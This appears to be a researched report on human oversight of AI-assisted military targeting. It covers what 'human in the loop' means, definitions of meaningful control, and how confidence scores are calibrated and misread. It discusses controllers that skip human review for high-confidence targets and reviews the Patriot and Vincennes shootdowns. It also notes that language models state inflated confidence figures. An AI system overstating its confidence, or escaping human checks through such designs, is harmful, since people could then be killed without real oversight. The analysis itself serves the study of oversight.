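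In everyday speech, though, keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act. Wilson and colleagues think writers have confused the two senses, so that someone who only receives information sounds like someone in control. They add that a decision system usually takes in data from many sources and sends no results back to those sources. Some experimental systems do contain a real loop, because they learn continuously from human corrections, but its purpose is to improve the program, not to oversee it.

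Their claim needs a qualification when applied to targeting. The damage assessment after one attack can affect the choice of the next target, so the targeting cycle as a whole does include feedback. But that feedback comes from the damage assessment rather than the officer's approval, and an officer who approves an attack on the truck may never learn whether it was a launcher.

The paper's title is modelled on "greenwashing", the practice of making a product look better for the environment than it is. Institutions can have a similar reason to overstate human involvement. Wilson and colleagues note that the EU's proposed AI liability rules, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies an incentive to claim human involvement without saying what the human did. The paper also cites a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI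 together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. These findings make it unsafe to assume that adding a person improves the result, though they do not establish what happens in a targeting cell.

### Decisions spread over many people and programs

Bode doubts the assumption, shared by both criticisms, that the human and the machine are separate parties. She describes "distributed agency", in which the capacity to decide and act arises from the way people and software work together, and either may have the larger share. For example, a screen with a single option and an "approve" button gives the machine the larger share.

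DiNapoli describes a 2020 American army exercise that linked three programs. One combined data from many sensors, another recognised threats and produced coordinates, and a third paired each target with a weapon. If the truck went through such a chain, software would have selected the data, labelled the vehicle and proposed the weapon before the officer saw anything. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes a related danger, the "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander sees.

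Bode wants armed forces to map who or what shapes each step of the targeting cycle, then decide where it is acceptable for the machine to have more influence than people. She suggests that such an imbalance may matter less in data processing than in target nomination. Her proposal suits the cycle better than a single label such as "human in the loop", but treating agency as shared among everyone involved could leave nobody answerable. Bode acknowledges that the law needs humans who can be held responsible, and she does not propose to drop that requirement.

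An earlier attempt, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), measures how much of an outcome is due to the person and how much to the machine. When the two have similar preferences, the person's share depends largely on their relative abilities. If the software distinguishes launchers from lorries much better than the officer can, a sensible officer will usually follow it and so contribute little, however carefully they review its output. The model also implies that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share, because the same information may flow between person and machine. That result does not account for time, which is a large omission in war, where the chance to veto may pass in seconds while an approval can wait.

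### In defence of open wording

The best argument for vague requirements is that weapons and missions differ. Requiring two minutes of review before every attack would make C-RAM useless, because the mortar round would land before the review ended. But a rule loose enough for C-RAM would also let the officer approve an attack on the truck at a glance.

The legal scholar Charlie Trumbull, whom DiNapoli quotes, notes that the law of war already depends on ambiguous standards such as "all feasible precautions". Such standards give states some discretion, and later practice clarifies them. Crootof has called the vagueness of "meaningful human control" its strength. DiNapoli compares the phrase with the "reasonable person" of accident law, a general standard that also developed in response to new technology.

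Courts gave the reasonable person standard content over many public cases, but few targeting decisions reach a court and armed forces keep most of the records secret, so a vague targeting standard may stay vague for a long time. The argument for vague wording also doesn't justify leaving out information. A ministry can leave "sufficient time" to commanders' judgement and still specify who reviews the truck and whether that person gets the video.

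Defenders can also reply that the commander is responsible anyway. DiNapoli, who would spread responsibility more widely, imagines a commander who orders an AI-enabled drone to attack a man in his thirties wearing a blue hat within a small area. The drone kills a civilian. If many men there fitted the description, the commander and the intelligence staff bear most of the responsibility. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, the designers and testers may be responsible. If the drone could never tell the two colours apart and the commander didn't know, perhaps those who trained its operators are responsible.

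But the wrong person can be held responsible afterwards. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator who takes the blame for a system over which he or she had little control. The disagreement is partly about what the human is there to do. A signature does much to ensure that someone answers for an attack, but it helps prevent a wrongful attack only if the person signing has the means to notice the error.

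### Meaningful control and appropriate judgement

"Meaningful human control" became an international proposal through a briefing paper for a 2014 expert meeting on autonomous weapons. Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, published the paper. States have not agreed on a definition, so DiNapoli compares definitions from four organisations, including the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts, and then offers his own.

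| Definition | What people must know | Time | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC (2014) | Full awareness of the target area and the situation | Enough to deliberate on the target and the likely harm | A means to suspend or abort the attack quickly |
| CNAS (2015) | Enough about the target, weapon and context to act lawfully | Not stated | Not required |
| Article 36 (2016) | Accurate information on the intended outcome, the technology and the context | Human judgement and action must be "timely" | Potential for timely intervention |
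| ICRC (2017) | Enough about the weapon, its surroundings and how they interact | Limits on how long the weapon operates | Supervision and the ability to intervene |
| DiNapoli (2026) | Enough to understand the system's outcomes | Not stated | Ability to shape outcomes, at any stage |

All of these definitions improve on "in the loop" by addressing the quality of the human contribution. The officer who approves the truck after two seconds without watching the video clearly fails ICRAC's test, which also requires "active cognitive participation", and very probably fails CNAS's, which requires an informed and conscious decision. None of the definitions sets a minimum review time or lists the evidence a reviewer must see. All except DiNapoli's concern weapons, so a drafter would have to adapt them to software that only nominates targets.

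DiNapoli's version gives a less certain result. He thinks people can exercise control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and that less involvement in one role requires more in another. He would not count an operator who presses the button by reflex as a source of control, but very thorough testing might compensate. On his account, even C-RAM in fully automatic mode can be under meaningful human control, because engineers put their judgement into the software beforehand. His standard therefore requires more understanding than "in the loop" does, but it does not always require a person to act before an attack.

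It is also hard to show that anyone understands a machine-learning system. DiNapoli holds that an analyst who asks an AI platform for ten priority targets has only an illusion of control if the platform's developers do not understand how it produces its output. He accepts, however, that extensive testing can provide this understanding, much as Kepler knew how the planets moved before Newton explained why. Whether the truck's software counts as understood depends on how far one trusts tests to predict its behaviour on a new road.

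The United States has consistently rejected a "human control" standard and prefers the "appropriate levels of human judgment" of Directive 3000.09. DiNapoli thinks American diplomats have at times read control too narrowly, as manual control. The diplomats say machines should carry out commanders' intentions, and he asks how anyone could ensure this without control. His question is fair, and in practice the two standards may differ less than the diplomacy suggests. But "appropriate" is a weaker word than "meaningful", because somebody could argue that the appropriate level of judgment at a given step is none, while meaningful control requires at least some control.

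### Writing it down

One way to be more exact is to describe the software before the human. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) asks writers to name the particular system and state whether its role is advisory, recommendatory or executory. Software that labels the truck would be advisory, software that proposes striking it would be recommendatory, and a weapon that fires by itself would be executory. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* instead classifies the person's involvement by how it causes the result. On a natural reading of the title's two terms, the officer's part is constitutive if no target is approved without it, and corrective if the officer can only change or stop what the system has already decided.

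Other proposals would involve humans at a different stage. Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that last-minute approval is least reliable when the stakes are highest. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and a white van appears. Soldiers must risk either letting an attacker through or killing civilians, and no method removes both risks. Santoro wants senior people to decide in advance how to balance these risks, through the system's design and the rules for its use. Operators would then watch for signs that the system as a whole was going wrong instead of deciding what to do about each van.

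He answers the objection that every battle is different by asking why a tired operator should cope better with novelty than a model trained on extensive data. He argues that if soldiers rely on systematic cues, engineers can in principle build those cues into the model. This reply is strong when the operator has, in his words, "no more information than the system itself possesses". It fails when the operator knows something else, for instance from a radio message that has just reported an aid convoy of white vans. His plan also depends on the commander with the cut-off, who can catch a general fault in the software but not an error in a single case, such as that of the family on the road.

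Some decisions are also hard to settle in advance because they depend on circumstances at the time. In British targeting practice, according to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser addresses whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser addresses whether they should. The article gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret ceasefire talks, and who is about to leave for an unknown place. A cut-off chosen a month earlier would not account for those talks.

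The same article says that a reported tempo of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. That assumes decisions are made one at a time, whereas several teams working in parallel would have longer for each. The article proposes giving the reviewer an AI system too, which would challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This might catch errors that a hurried officer would miss, but it would also give the officer another machine's output to check.

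The article also requires that investigators be able to reconstruct how a system reached a nomination. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, a review established what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed. A requirement for the truck could provide for this kind of review from the start. It might oblige an analyst to watch the original footage before the nomination goes to legal review and to note at least one fact that does not come from the software. The analyst could reject the nomination without giving reasons, and it would lapse if nobody acted. A log would record what the analyst opened, for how long, and what the analyst decided. It would show that the analyst had the chance to watch the footage, but not that they paid attention, since a video can play unwatched. Auditors could test attention better by including nominations they know to be false in exercises and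 counting how many the analysts reject.

A rule like that works only if the software can show the footage, accept a refusal and keep the log. Those features depend largely on what the buyer asked for. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They traced a hypothetical program that combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets through the documents and decisions that the planning phase requires. For comparison, they did the same with a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

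They rated the guidance on five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. It was explicit on testing and partial on data, cybersecurity, long-term maintenance and human oversight. The Pentagon's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI set expectations about accountability and human supervision, but the pathway does not require an oversight plan, and no fixed review before development begins checks that people can override the system. Ordinary review was enough for the flight planner, because its logic is transparent and a user can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather. Users of the targeting system would have to supervise probabilistic recommendations and recognise when the system was working outside the conditions it was built for.

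The study was an analysis of documents, so it does not show that any real programme lacks proper oversight. A single analyst assigned the ratings, the programme was fictional, and the study stopped at the planning phase, after which a capable office might fill the gaps itself. Lugo and Davis propose a separate route for AI within the pathway, with mandatory content on human oversight. Unless that content is specified in detail, a programme office could complete the section by writing only that a human remains in the loop.

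## What a confidence figure means and why two operators can act on it differently

An officer who has the footage, the time and the power to refuse still has to interpret the 0.85 confidence figure beside the truck. It can be read as an 85 per cent chance that the truck is a launcher only if the system's figures match how often it is correct in conditions like those on this road. Two officers who both read it that way can still have good reasons to decide differently.

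### From raw numbers to a score

An image classifier is usually a neural network, a program that passes a picture through many layers of arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the values used in that arithmetic. The last layer produces one raw number for each class of object, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into scores between 0 and 1. Softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the raw numbers are 3.2 for launcher, 1.2 for lorry and 0 for bus, the powers are about 24.5, 3.3 and 1. These add up to just under 29, so the launcher's score is 0.85.

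This procedure doesn't measure how often the network is right. The division makes the scores add up to 1 even if the picture shows something outside the three classes, such as a combine harvester. If training had doubled all the raw numbers, the classes would rank in the same order, but the launcher would score 0.98.

Softmax scores follow the basic rules of probability but are not guaranteed to be calibrated, as Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*. They trained a network to tell vehicles from animals in tiny colour pictures, compared its scores with the correct answers for 10,000 test pictures, and found the scores were far too close to 0 and 1. Under the correction that best fitted the results, a score of 0.85 for "vehicle" corresponds to a probability of about 0.54, and even a score of 0.99 to only 0.66. This was one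 small network, and others need much milder corrections. A poorly calibrated network can still classify pictures accurately, because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest.

### How calibration is tested

Testers collect results for which they know the truth, group them by score, and compare the average score in each group with the share that were right. Of 200 results scored around 0.85, about 170 should be correct. If only 140 are, the gap for that group is 0.15. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), averages these gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

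ECE = sum over all groups of (n / N) × |share correct − average score|

Here n is the number of results in the group and N is the number in the whole test. A perfectly calibrated system has an ECE of zero.

A program can have a low ECE without being able to tell launchers from other vehicles. If half the vehicles in a test are launchers, a program that ignores the pictures and marks every vehicle 0.50 has an ECE of zero. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 for a launcher, 0 for anything else), reveals this flaw. Lower scores are better, and this program would score 0.25, while a calibrated program that marked half the vehicles 0.90 and half 0.10 would score 0.09.

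A model that tests well on clear pictures may also become less accurate and more overconfident in bad weather. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on four sets of satellite and aerial pictures, first clean and then with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. On clean pictures, average accuracy was 84 per cent and ECE was about 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34 per cent at the third level of cloud and 15 per cent at the fifth, where cloud covered the whole picture. Confidence fell much less, so almost every model became overconfident, and at the fifth level ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. The models' calibration ranking on clean pictures gave almost no indication of their ranking under heavy cloud, so buyers cannot rely on a clean test to choose the model that will be best calibrated in those conditions.

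Lehmann and colleagues also tried standard repairs. Temperature scaling divides the raw numbers by a constant chosen on test data. With a constant of 2, the truck's 0.85 would become 0.64. They chose the constant on clean pictures because users seldom have labelled pictures of the bad conditions in advance. The repair could not counteract the damage. A more complex statistical method roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. The cloud was artificial and the task was not to find launchers, so the exact figures do not apply to targeting.

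An officer also cannot correct the scores simply by lowering them all. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection in unfamiliar settings, notes that detectors may become underconfident as well as overconfident, and that the error can vary with the object's class, its size and the region.

Armed forces could watch for the change instead. Franck and colleagues designed a chart that accumulates evidence of a new mismatch between scores and outcomes. They trained and recalibrated a network on pictures that included no birds or aeroplanes, ran it on 3,500 pictures, and then made birds and aeroplanes half of the pictures that followed. The chart detected the change within 33 pictures. However, it needs the true answer for each picture, which a targeting staff may get weeks later or never.

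### When a language model states its confidence

A language model can also answer "85 per cent", but it generates those words the same way as the rest of its reply. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such a model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they express it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites consistent evidence from tests in which small models (3 to 9 billion parameters), simply asked for a percentage, gave near-maximum confidence over 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they were right.

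*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 larger and smaller models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. In one test, a model was given a person's sex and minimum age, guessed their age at death, and stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the correct age. For guesses to be within one year, the models averaged 34.2 per cent confidence when the true probability was 9.6 per cent. For twenty years, they were too cautious, averaging 80.5 per cent confidence when the true probability was 92.0 per cent. Most models without a reasoning stage also rounded their figures, 91.4 per cent of which were multiples of five in this test, so an "85" from one of them may mean little more than "fairly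 sure".

These figures can be informative. Among the five models that reason before answering, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability in the age test, compared with 0.48 for the others. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. However, none of them were tested on targets, and a stated figure must be checked against outcomes, just like a classifier's score. An officer who sees only "0.85" can't tell which kind of program produced it.

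### How many of the vehicles are launchers

Calibration can fail even if the camera, the weather and the vehicles' appearance stay the same, because launchers become rarer. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other trucks. It then examines 1,000 vehicles on each of three roads:

| Launchers among 1,000 vehicles | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
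|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The detector is equally good on all three roads, which differ only in their base rate, the share of real targets among the objects it examines.

The same arithmetic applies to a score. A probability of 0.85 means odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. If the testers calibrated the software on pictures in which half the vehicles were launchers, the odds before it analyzed a picture were 1 to 1, so the picture multiplied them by 5.7. On a road where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, the odds start at 1 to 9. Multiplying by 5.7 gives 0.63 to 1, a probability of only 0.39, although the screen would still show 0.85.

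*Beyond Predictions* (2025), a study of how AI systems should communicate their strengths and weaknesses, notes that people often ignore base rates when they reason about probabilities. But one officer may know from this morning's intelligence that the launcher unit has left the district, while a colleague on the next shift does not. The first officer is right to give the confidence figure less weight, unless the software has already taken that intelligence into account.

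### What each mistake costs

Now suppose that 0.85 really is the probability and both officers know it. They may still disagree, because approving and rejecting risk different mistakes. Let W be the cost of striking a wrong target, M the cost of sparing a real one, and p the probability that the truck is a launcher. Approval goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Rejection goes wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. Approval has the lower expected cost when

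(1 − p)W < pM, which rearranges to p > W / (W + M).

The right-hand side is the officer's approval threshold. An officer who considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as a missed launcher has a threshold of 9/10, or 0.90, and rejects the strike on the truck. One who considers it three times as bad has a threshold of 3/4, or 0.75, and approves it. Neither has misunderstood the software, and they would agree if the score were 0.95 or 0.60. Better software would therefore reduce their disagreements by producing fewer scores between 0.75 and 0.90.

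The officers could also ask for another look. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which studies when software should pass a case to a reviewer, traces the option of declining to decide to Chow's work on the "reject option". Suppose a further check always reveals the truth, and the loss from checking is 0.3 times the loss from missing a launcher. With M set at 1, the stricter officer's expected loss is 1.35 for approving, 0.85 for rejecting and 0.3 for checking. The other officer's is 0.45, 0.85 and 0.3, so both should check. If the truck is about to leave and delay raises the loss from checking to 0.9, the stricter officer rejects and the other approves again. Time pressure can therefore make the officers disagree when they would otherwise both have checked.

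The formula helps explain why officers differ, but meeting its threshold does not make an attack lawful. If an officer thought a missed launcher four times as bad as a wrong strike, the formula would set the threshold at 0.20, and the officer would approve attacks of which as many as four in five hit something else. A lorry that is probably civilian is not a lawful target, however valuable it is to destroy launchers. The duty to verify the target still applies at 0.95, where both officers could approve without a check under the formula.

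### Reading the same figure differently

The officers may also perceive 0.85 differently. Psychologists often describe such distortions on a scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale 0.50 is zero and 0.85 is about 1.73. An officer who is not very sensitive to changes in confidence might in effect halve 1.73 to 0.87, which converts back to a probability of about 0.70. An officer who exaggerates differences might multiply it by 1.5 to get 2.60, a probability of about 0.93. Neither has to do any arithmetic to act as if the screen had shown the distorted probability.

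Both distortions appeared in *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, where most of the 22 participants overestimated small relative frequencies and underestimated large ones, while a few did the reverse. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) applied the same kind of model to AI confidence and added a second quantity, baseline trust, which raises or lowers every reading. Its 200 online participants began with an average sensitivity of 0.69 and enough baseline trust to read a stated 50 per cent as about 65 per cent. Someone with those two averages would read a stated 85 per cent as 86 per cent, because the extra trust offsets the low sensitivity. Individuals varied widely, so an accurate average would not mean that each operator read the figure accurately.

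Perception can reverse the decisions that the officers' values would produce:

| Officer | W/M | Threshold | Probability acted on | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 0.85 at face value | 9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Reject |
| Takes 0.85 at face value | 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | Approve |
| Halves the log-odds | 3 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Reject |
| Multiplies the log-odds by 1.5 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.93 | Approve |
| Knows that one vehicle in ten here is a launcher, not half | 3 | 0.75 | 0.39 | Reject |

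A supervisor who sees three rejections in the log cannot tell which officer is cautious, which misreads numbers and which knows something about the road. To find out, the supervisor would have to ask each officer what probability they had in mind and what evidence they based it on, or test the officers on many cases with different scores.

Training might reduce the differences in how operators interpret confidence figures. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, participants watched moving dots, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The dots gave no useful information, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant. They saw the result after each of 50 trials. When the AI was overconfident, their accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten trials to 87 per cent in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably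 wrong, 44 per cent of participants failed to learn the pattern. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder if feedback comes late or not at all, as it often does in targeting. Exercises with known answers could supply prompt feedback, but operators would learn how confidence relates to accuracy in the exercise, and the relationship may differ in operations.

Discounting a confidence figure is a mistake only if the figure is calibrated. For the vehicle classifier that Franck and colleagues tested, the best correction multiplied the log-odds of its scores by only 0.17. An operator who halved the log-odds would therefore have been closer to the truth than one who took the scores at face value, and teaching everyone to read 0.85 as 0.85 would have made the first operator less accurate.

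When operators differ in what they know, staff have to share the intelligence with them, because a course can teach officers to ask about the base rate but not what it is on a given day. An order to use the same cost ratio could remove differences in values, but a commander would have to take responsibility for deciding how many wrong strikes to risk for each launcher destroyed.

### Two reviewers, one figure

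Armed forces might add a second reviewer to catch the first one's mistakes, but the second will catch fewer if both tend to misjudge the same lorries. Suppose the software gives high scores to 100 of 1,000 lorries that are not launchers. A reviewer who approves 80 per cent of the high-scoring lorries and 2 per cent of the rest would wrongly approve 98. If a second reviewer had the same overall error rate but made mistakes unrelated to the first's, both would approve only about 10 of those 98.

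But the second reviewer sees the same scores. Of the 80 high-scoring lorries that the first reviewer approved, the second approves 80 per cent, or 64. Almost none of the low-scoring lorries get both approvals. The pair therefore lets through 64 lorries instead of 10. Neither reviewer knew what the other had decided, but their errors coincided because both relied on the same misleading scores.

An officer can also count one piece of evidence twice. Suppose an analyst looks at the software's label and tells the officer, "I'm about 85 per cent sure." Each 85 per cent figure gives odds of 5.7 to 1. If the officer starts from even odds and treats the software and the analyst as separate sources, the combined odds are about 32 to 1, a probability of 0.97, even though the analyst has added no new evidence about the truck.

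A second reviewer is more useful if they judge the footage before seeing the score, or work from another source such as intercepted radio traffic. A reviewer who hasn't seen the score is still not fully independent if they look at the same footage as the software, because a good decoy could fool both.

### Letting confidence decide who checks

Some designs use confidence to decide whether a human checks a result at all. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff (2022) propose one for large wars in their conference paper *Expediting the targeting process responsibly using artificial intelligence*. They expect software to find thousands of possible targets in satellite images within seconds, far more than analysts could inspect quickly. Their controller would decide which stages of the process need human verification for each target.

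The controller has two main inputs: the software's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. It uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to several categories, so that a tiny change in score does not abruptly change the level of human involvement. In one illustration, a confidence of 80 per cent counts as 85 per cent "high" and 15 per cent "moderate". Nine rules cover the combinations of low, moderate and high for the two inputs. Human involvement is minimal when confidence and risk tolerance are both high, and maximal when both are low. The controller averages the results of the rules that apply, weighting each by how well it fits.

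At the maximum level of human involvement, people verify the output of every stage. At the moderate level, they step in only if the classifier's confidence or the assessed risk to civilians and friendly forces does not meet a strict limit. At the minimum level, software carries out every stage except the last, in which an officer validates the target and authorises the attack. With the settings in that illustration, a commander who turned the dial fully up would get the minimum level for a truck marked 0.80, and so presumably for one marked 0.85.

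The design recognises that an urban operation and a force about to be overrun call for different amounts of caution, and it makes the commander state a preference. It does so imprecisely, however. Lowrance and colleagues think a dial more intuitive than a confidence threshold, but two commanders who set it at 70 may have quite different cost ratios in mind. A cut-off of 0.90 at least tells everyone that, if the scores are calibrated, up to one approved target in ten may be wrong. (Reports from Gaza describe cut-offs on scores for people.)

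The paper relies heavily on the final officer, whom it describes as a failsafe. At the minimum level, that officer reviews information and recommendations prepared by software, and the truck has already skipped earlier checks because of the software's own confidence score. If the score is wrong, the error that removed the analyst's check may also mislead the officer. The paper proposes experiments with the controller as future work and reports none.

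Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues in *Military AI*, an opinion article, that a confidence figure of 87 per cent is meaningful within the range of situations in which people have validated a system but means almost nothing outside it, even though the screen looks the same. He proposes that every figure come with the conditions under which it is valid. He also proposes that the system's authority to act by itself shrink automatically, and more of the decision pass to people, if the situation moves outside those conditions or calibrated confidence falls below what the stakes require.

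This rule improves on one based on confidence alone because it could send a truck marked 0.95 to an analyst if the software had never been tested in snow. A buyer could also write the rule into a contract and audit it. But someone must decide what counts as a tested condition. Snow is easy to list, but a new kind of civilian lorry with a crane may go unnoticed until the software has mislabelled several. The rule would also send the most cases to analysts when conditions had changed everywhere at once, and the analysts might have no better view than the software.

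The main objection to both proposals is that they depend on calibration holding in the field. The controller would give a confidently wrong result the least review. Oktenli's rule avoids this only if something else detects that conditions have changed. Lehmann and colleagues tested the general idea by setting aside their models' least confident 10 per cent of results, and found that this did not solve the problem of confident errors. Lowrance and colleagues know that a classifier trained on exposed targets in summer may fail on half-hidden ones in winter, but they treat softmax scores as probabilities, and their controller has no input for the season.

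Recalibration may not help much with choosing which cases to review. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that temperature scaling, a recalibration method, left the order of cases unchanged, so analysts with time for a fixed number would still look at the same ones. The paper goes too far in calling calibration and good selection contradictory aims, because in a calibrated system results marked 0.60 are wrong more often than results marked 0.95, and reviewing the low scores therefore finds more errors. But it is right that lowering every score does not move a confident mistake up the review order.

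Statistical guarantees have a similar weakness. At a 2022 workshop on AI in the US Army, summarised in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), the computer scientist Aaron Roth described conformal prediction. This method replaces a single label with a set of labels that should include the true one, say, 95 per cent of the time. The truck might be labelled "launcher or crane lorry". Roth warned that the 95 per cent is an average over all cases, so the method could fail every time for a group that makes up less than 5 per cent of them. If crane lorries were that rare, the system could get every one of them wrong and still meet its guarantee. Roth also warned that the method assumes new data resemble the old. He presented a newer method that gives guarantees for particular groups and copes better when the data change.

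In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), a co-author of the controller, has since narrowed the range of tasks for which he considers measures of reliability suitable. He considers reliability a reasonable standard for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check the answer and retrain the model. He finds it much less helpful for plans or predictions of enemy intent, since a failed plan may still have been the best available. On this view, reliability is a suitable measure for the truck's label, but may not be for a program's 85 per cent confidence that the truck's crew intends to fire tonight. Pfaff also cites the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. A controller that removes human checks from high-confidence cases makes that inattention part of the procedure.

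Both proposals also cover only objects that the software has flagged. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study in which a detector, moved to unfamiliar road scenes with its old threshold, erred mostly by missing objects. A launcher that the software misses has no confidence figure and triggers no review. Lowrance and colleagues therefore want analysts to spot-check raw images without AI cues. Analysts could also judge a random sample of high-confidence detections without seeing the figures, which would show whether the software was still right about 85% of the time when it reported 0.85. This check would take some of the analysts' time every day, even when the software was right, and the controller was meant to save that time.

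## Accident investigations: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and USS Vincennes in 1988

Air defence crews had to judge computer-processed information long before decision-support systems displayed confidence figures for possible targets. In 1988 and 2003, American crews shot down aircraft that posed no threat. Official investigators reconstructed what the equipment had shown and what the crews had done, in detail that armed forces rarely publish.

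### A Tornado that looked like a missile

Patriot's main job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As the pilot began to descend, a Patriot battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the shootdown.

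The symbol came from rules in the Patriot computer, which classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics. The rules had to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad, and a Tornado descending towards its base fitted them. The inquiry board thought the rules should have reflected the threat from Iraq specifically.

The crew had few ways to check the computer's symbol for the aircraft. Their equipment sent the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. But a missing reply was already one of the computer's criteria, so it could not independently confirm the symbol. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft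 used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew still operated the battery but were cut off from the wider air picture.

Waiting might have saved the Tornado, because the board thought the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. However, the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had covered generic threats rather than false alarms. The crew followed their rules of engagement, but the board listed those rules among eight contributory factors, which also included the training, the faulty IFF and the route that planners had given the aircraft. Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the findings to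 Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

On 2 April two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). Much less is public about this case. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, indicates in an unclassified summary that Patriot had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In another incident an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

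The board considered Patriot a substantial success against Iraqi missiles but found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. First, IFF had performed very poorly, as it often had in exercises. Second, air defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks better than the 2003 war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles.

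This is the base-rate problem again. Suppose Patriot had recognised every real missile and mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000. It would still have raised about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones. The summary describes Patriot crews shooting at eleven targets, two of which were friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to match. The Tornado case shows why the software, displays and training matter. Even with full authority to refuse to fire, a crew that saw the same symbol, had the same minute to decide and had no wider picture of the airspace would have had little reason to refuse.

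### Seven minutes on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system of radars, computers and displays. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

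*Vincennes* and a frigate were already fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off. It left 27 minutes late from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. American intelligence had warned of a possible attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airfield.

| Time (GMT) | Recorded data on the aircraft | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away; IFF code 6760, in a mode that civil and military aircraft both use | An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
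| 06:50 | 34 miles, about 6,200 feet, climbing; still only code 6760 | A supervisor reports a military code linked to F-14s; another operator labels the track "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | The captain gets permission to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, then 14; 11,230 feet, then 12,000 | An operator starts to report that the aircraft is descending |
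| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing | The ship launches two missiles |

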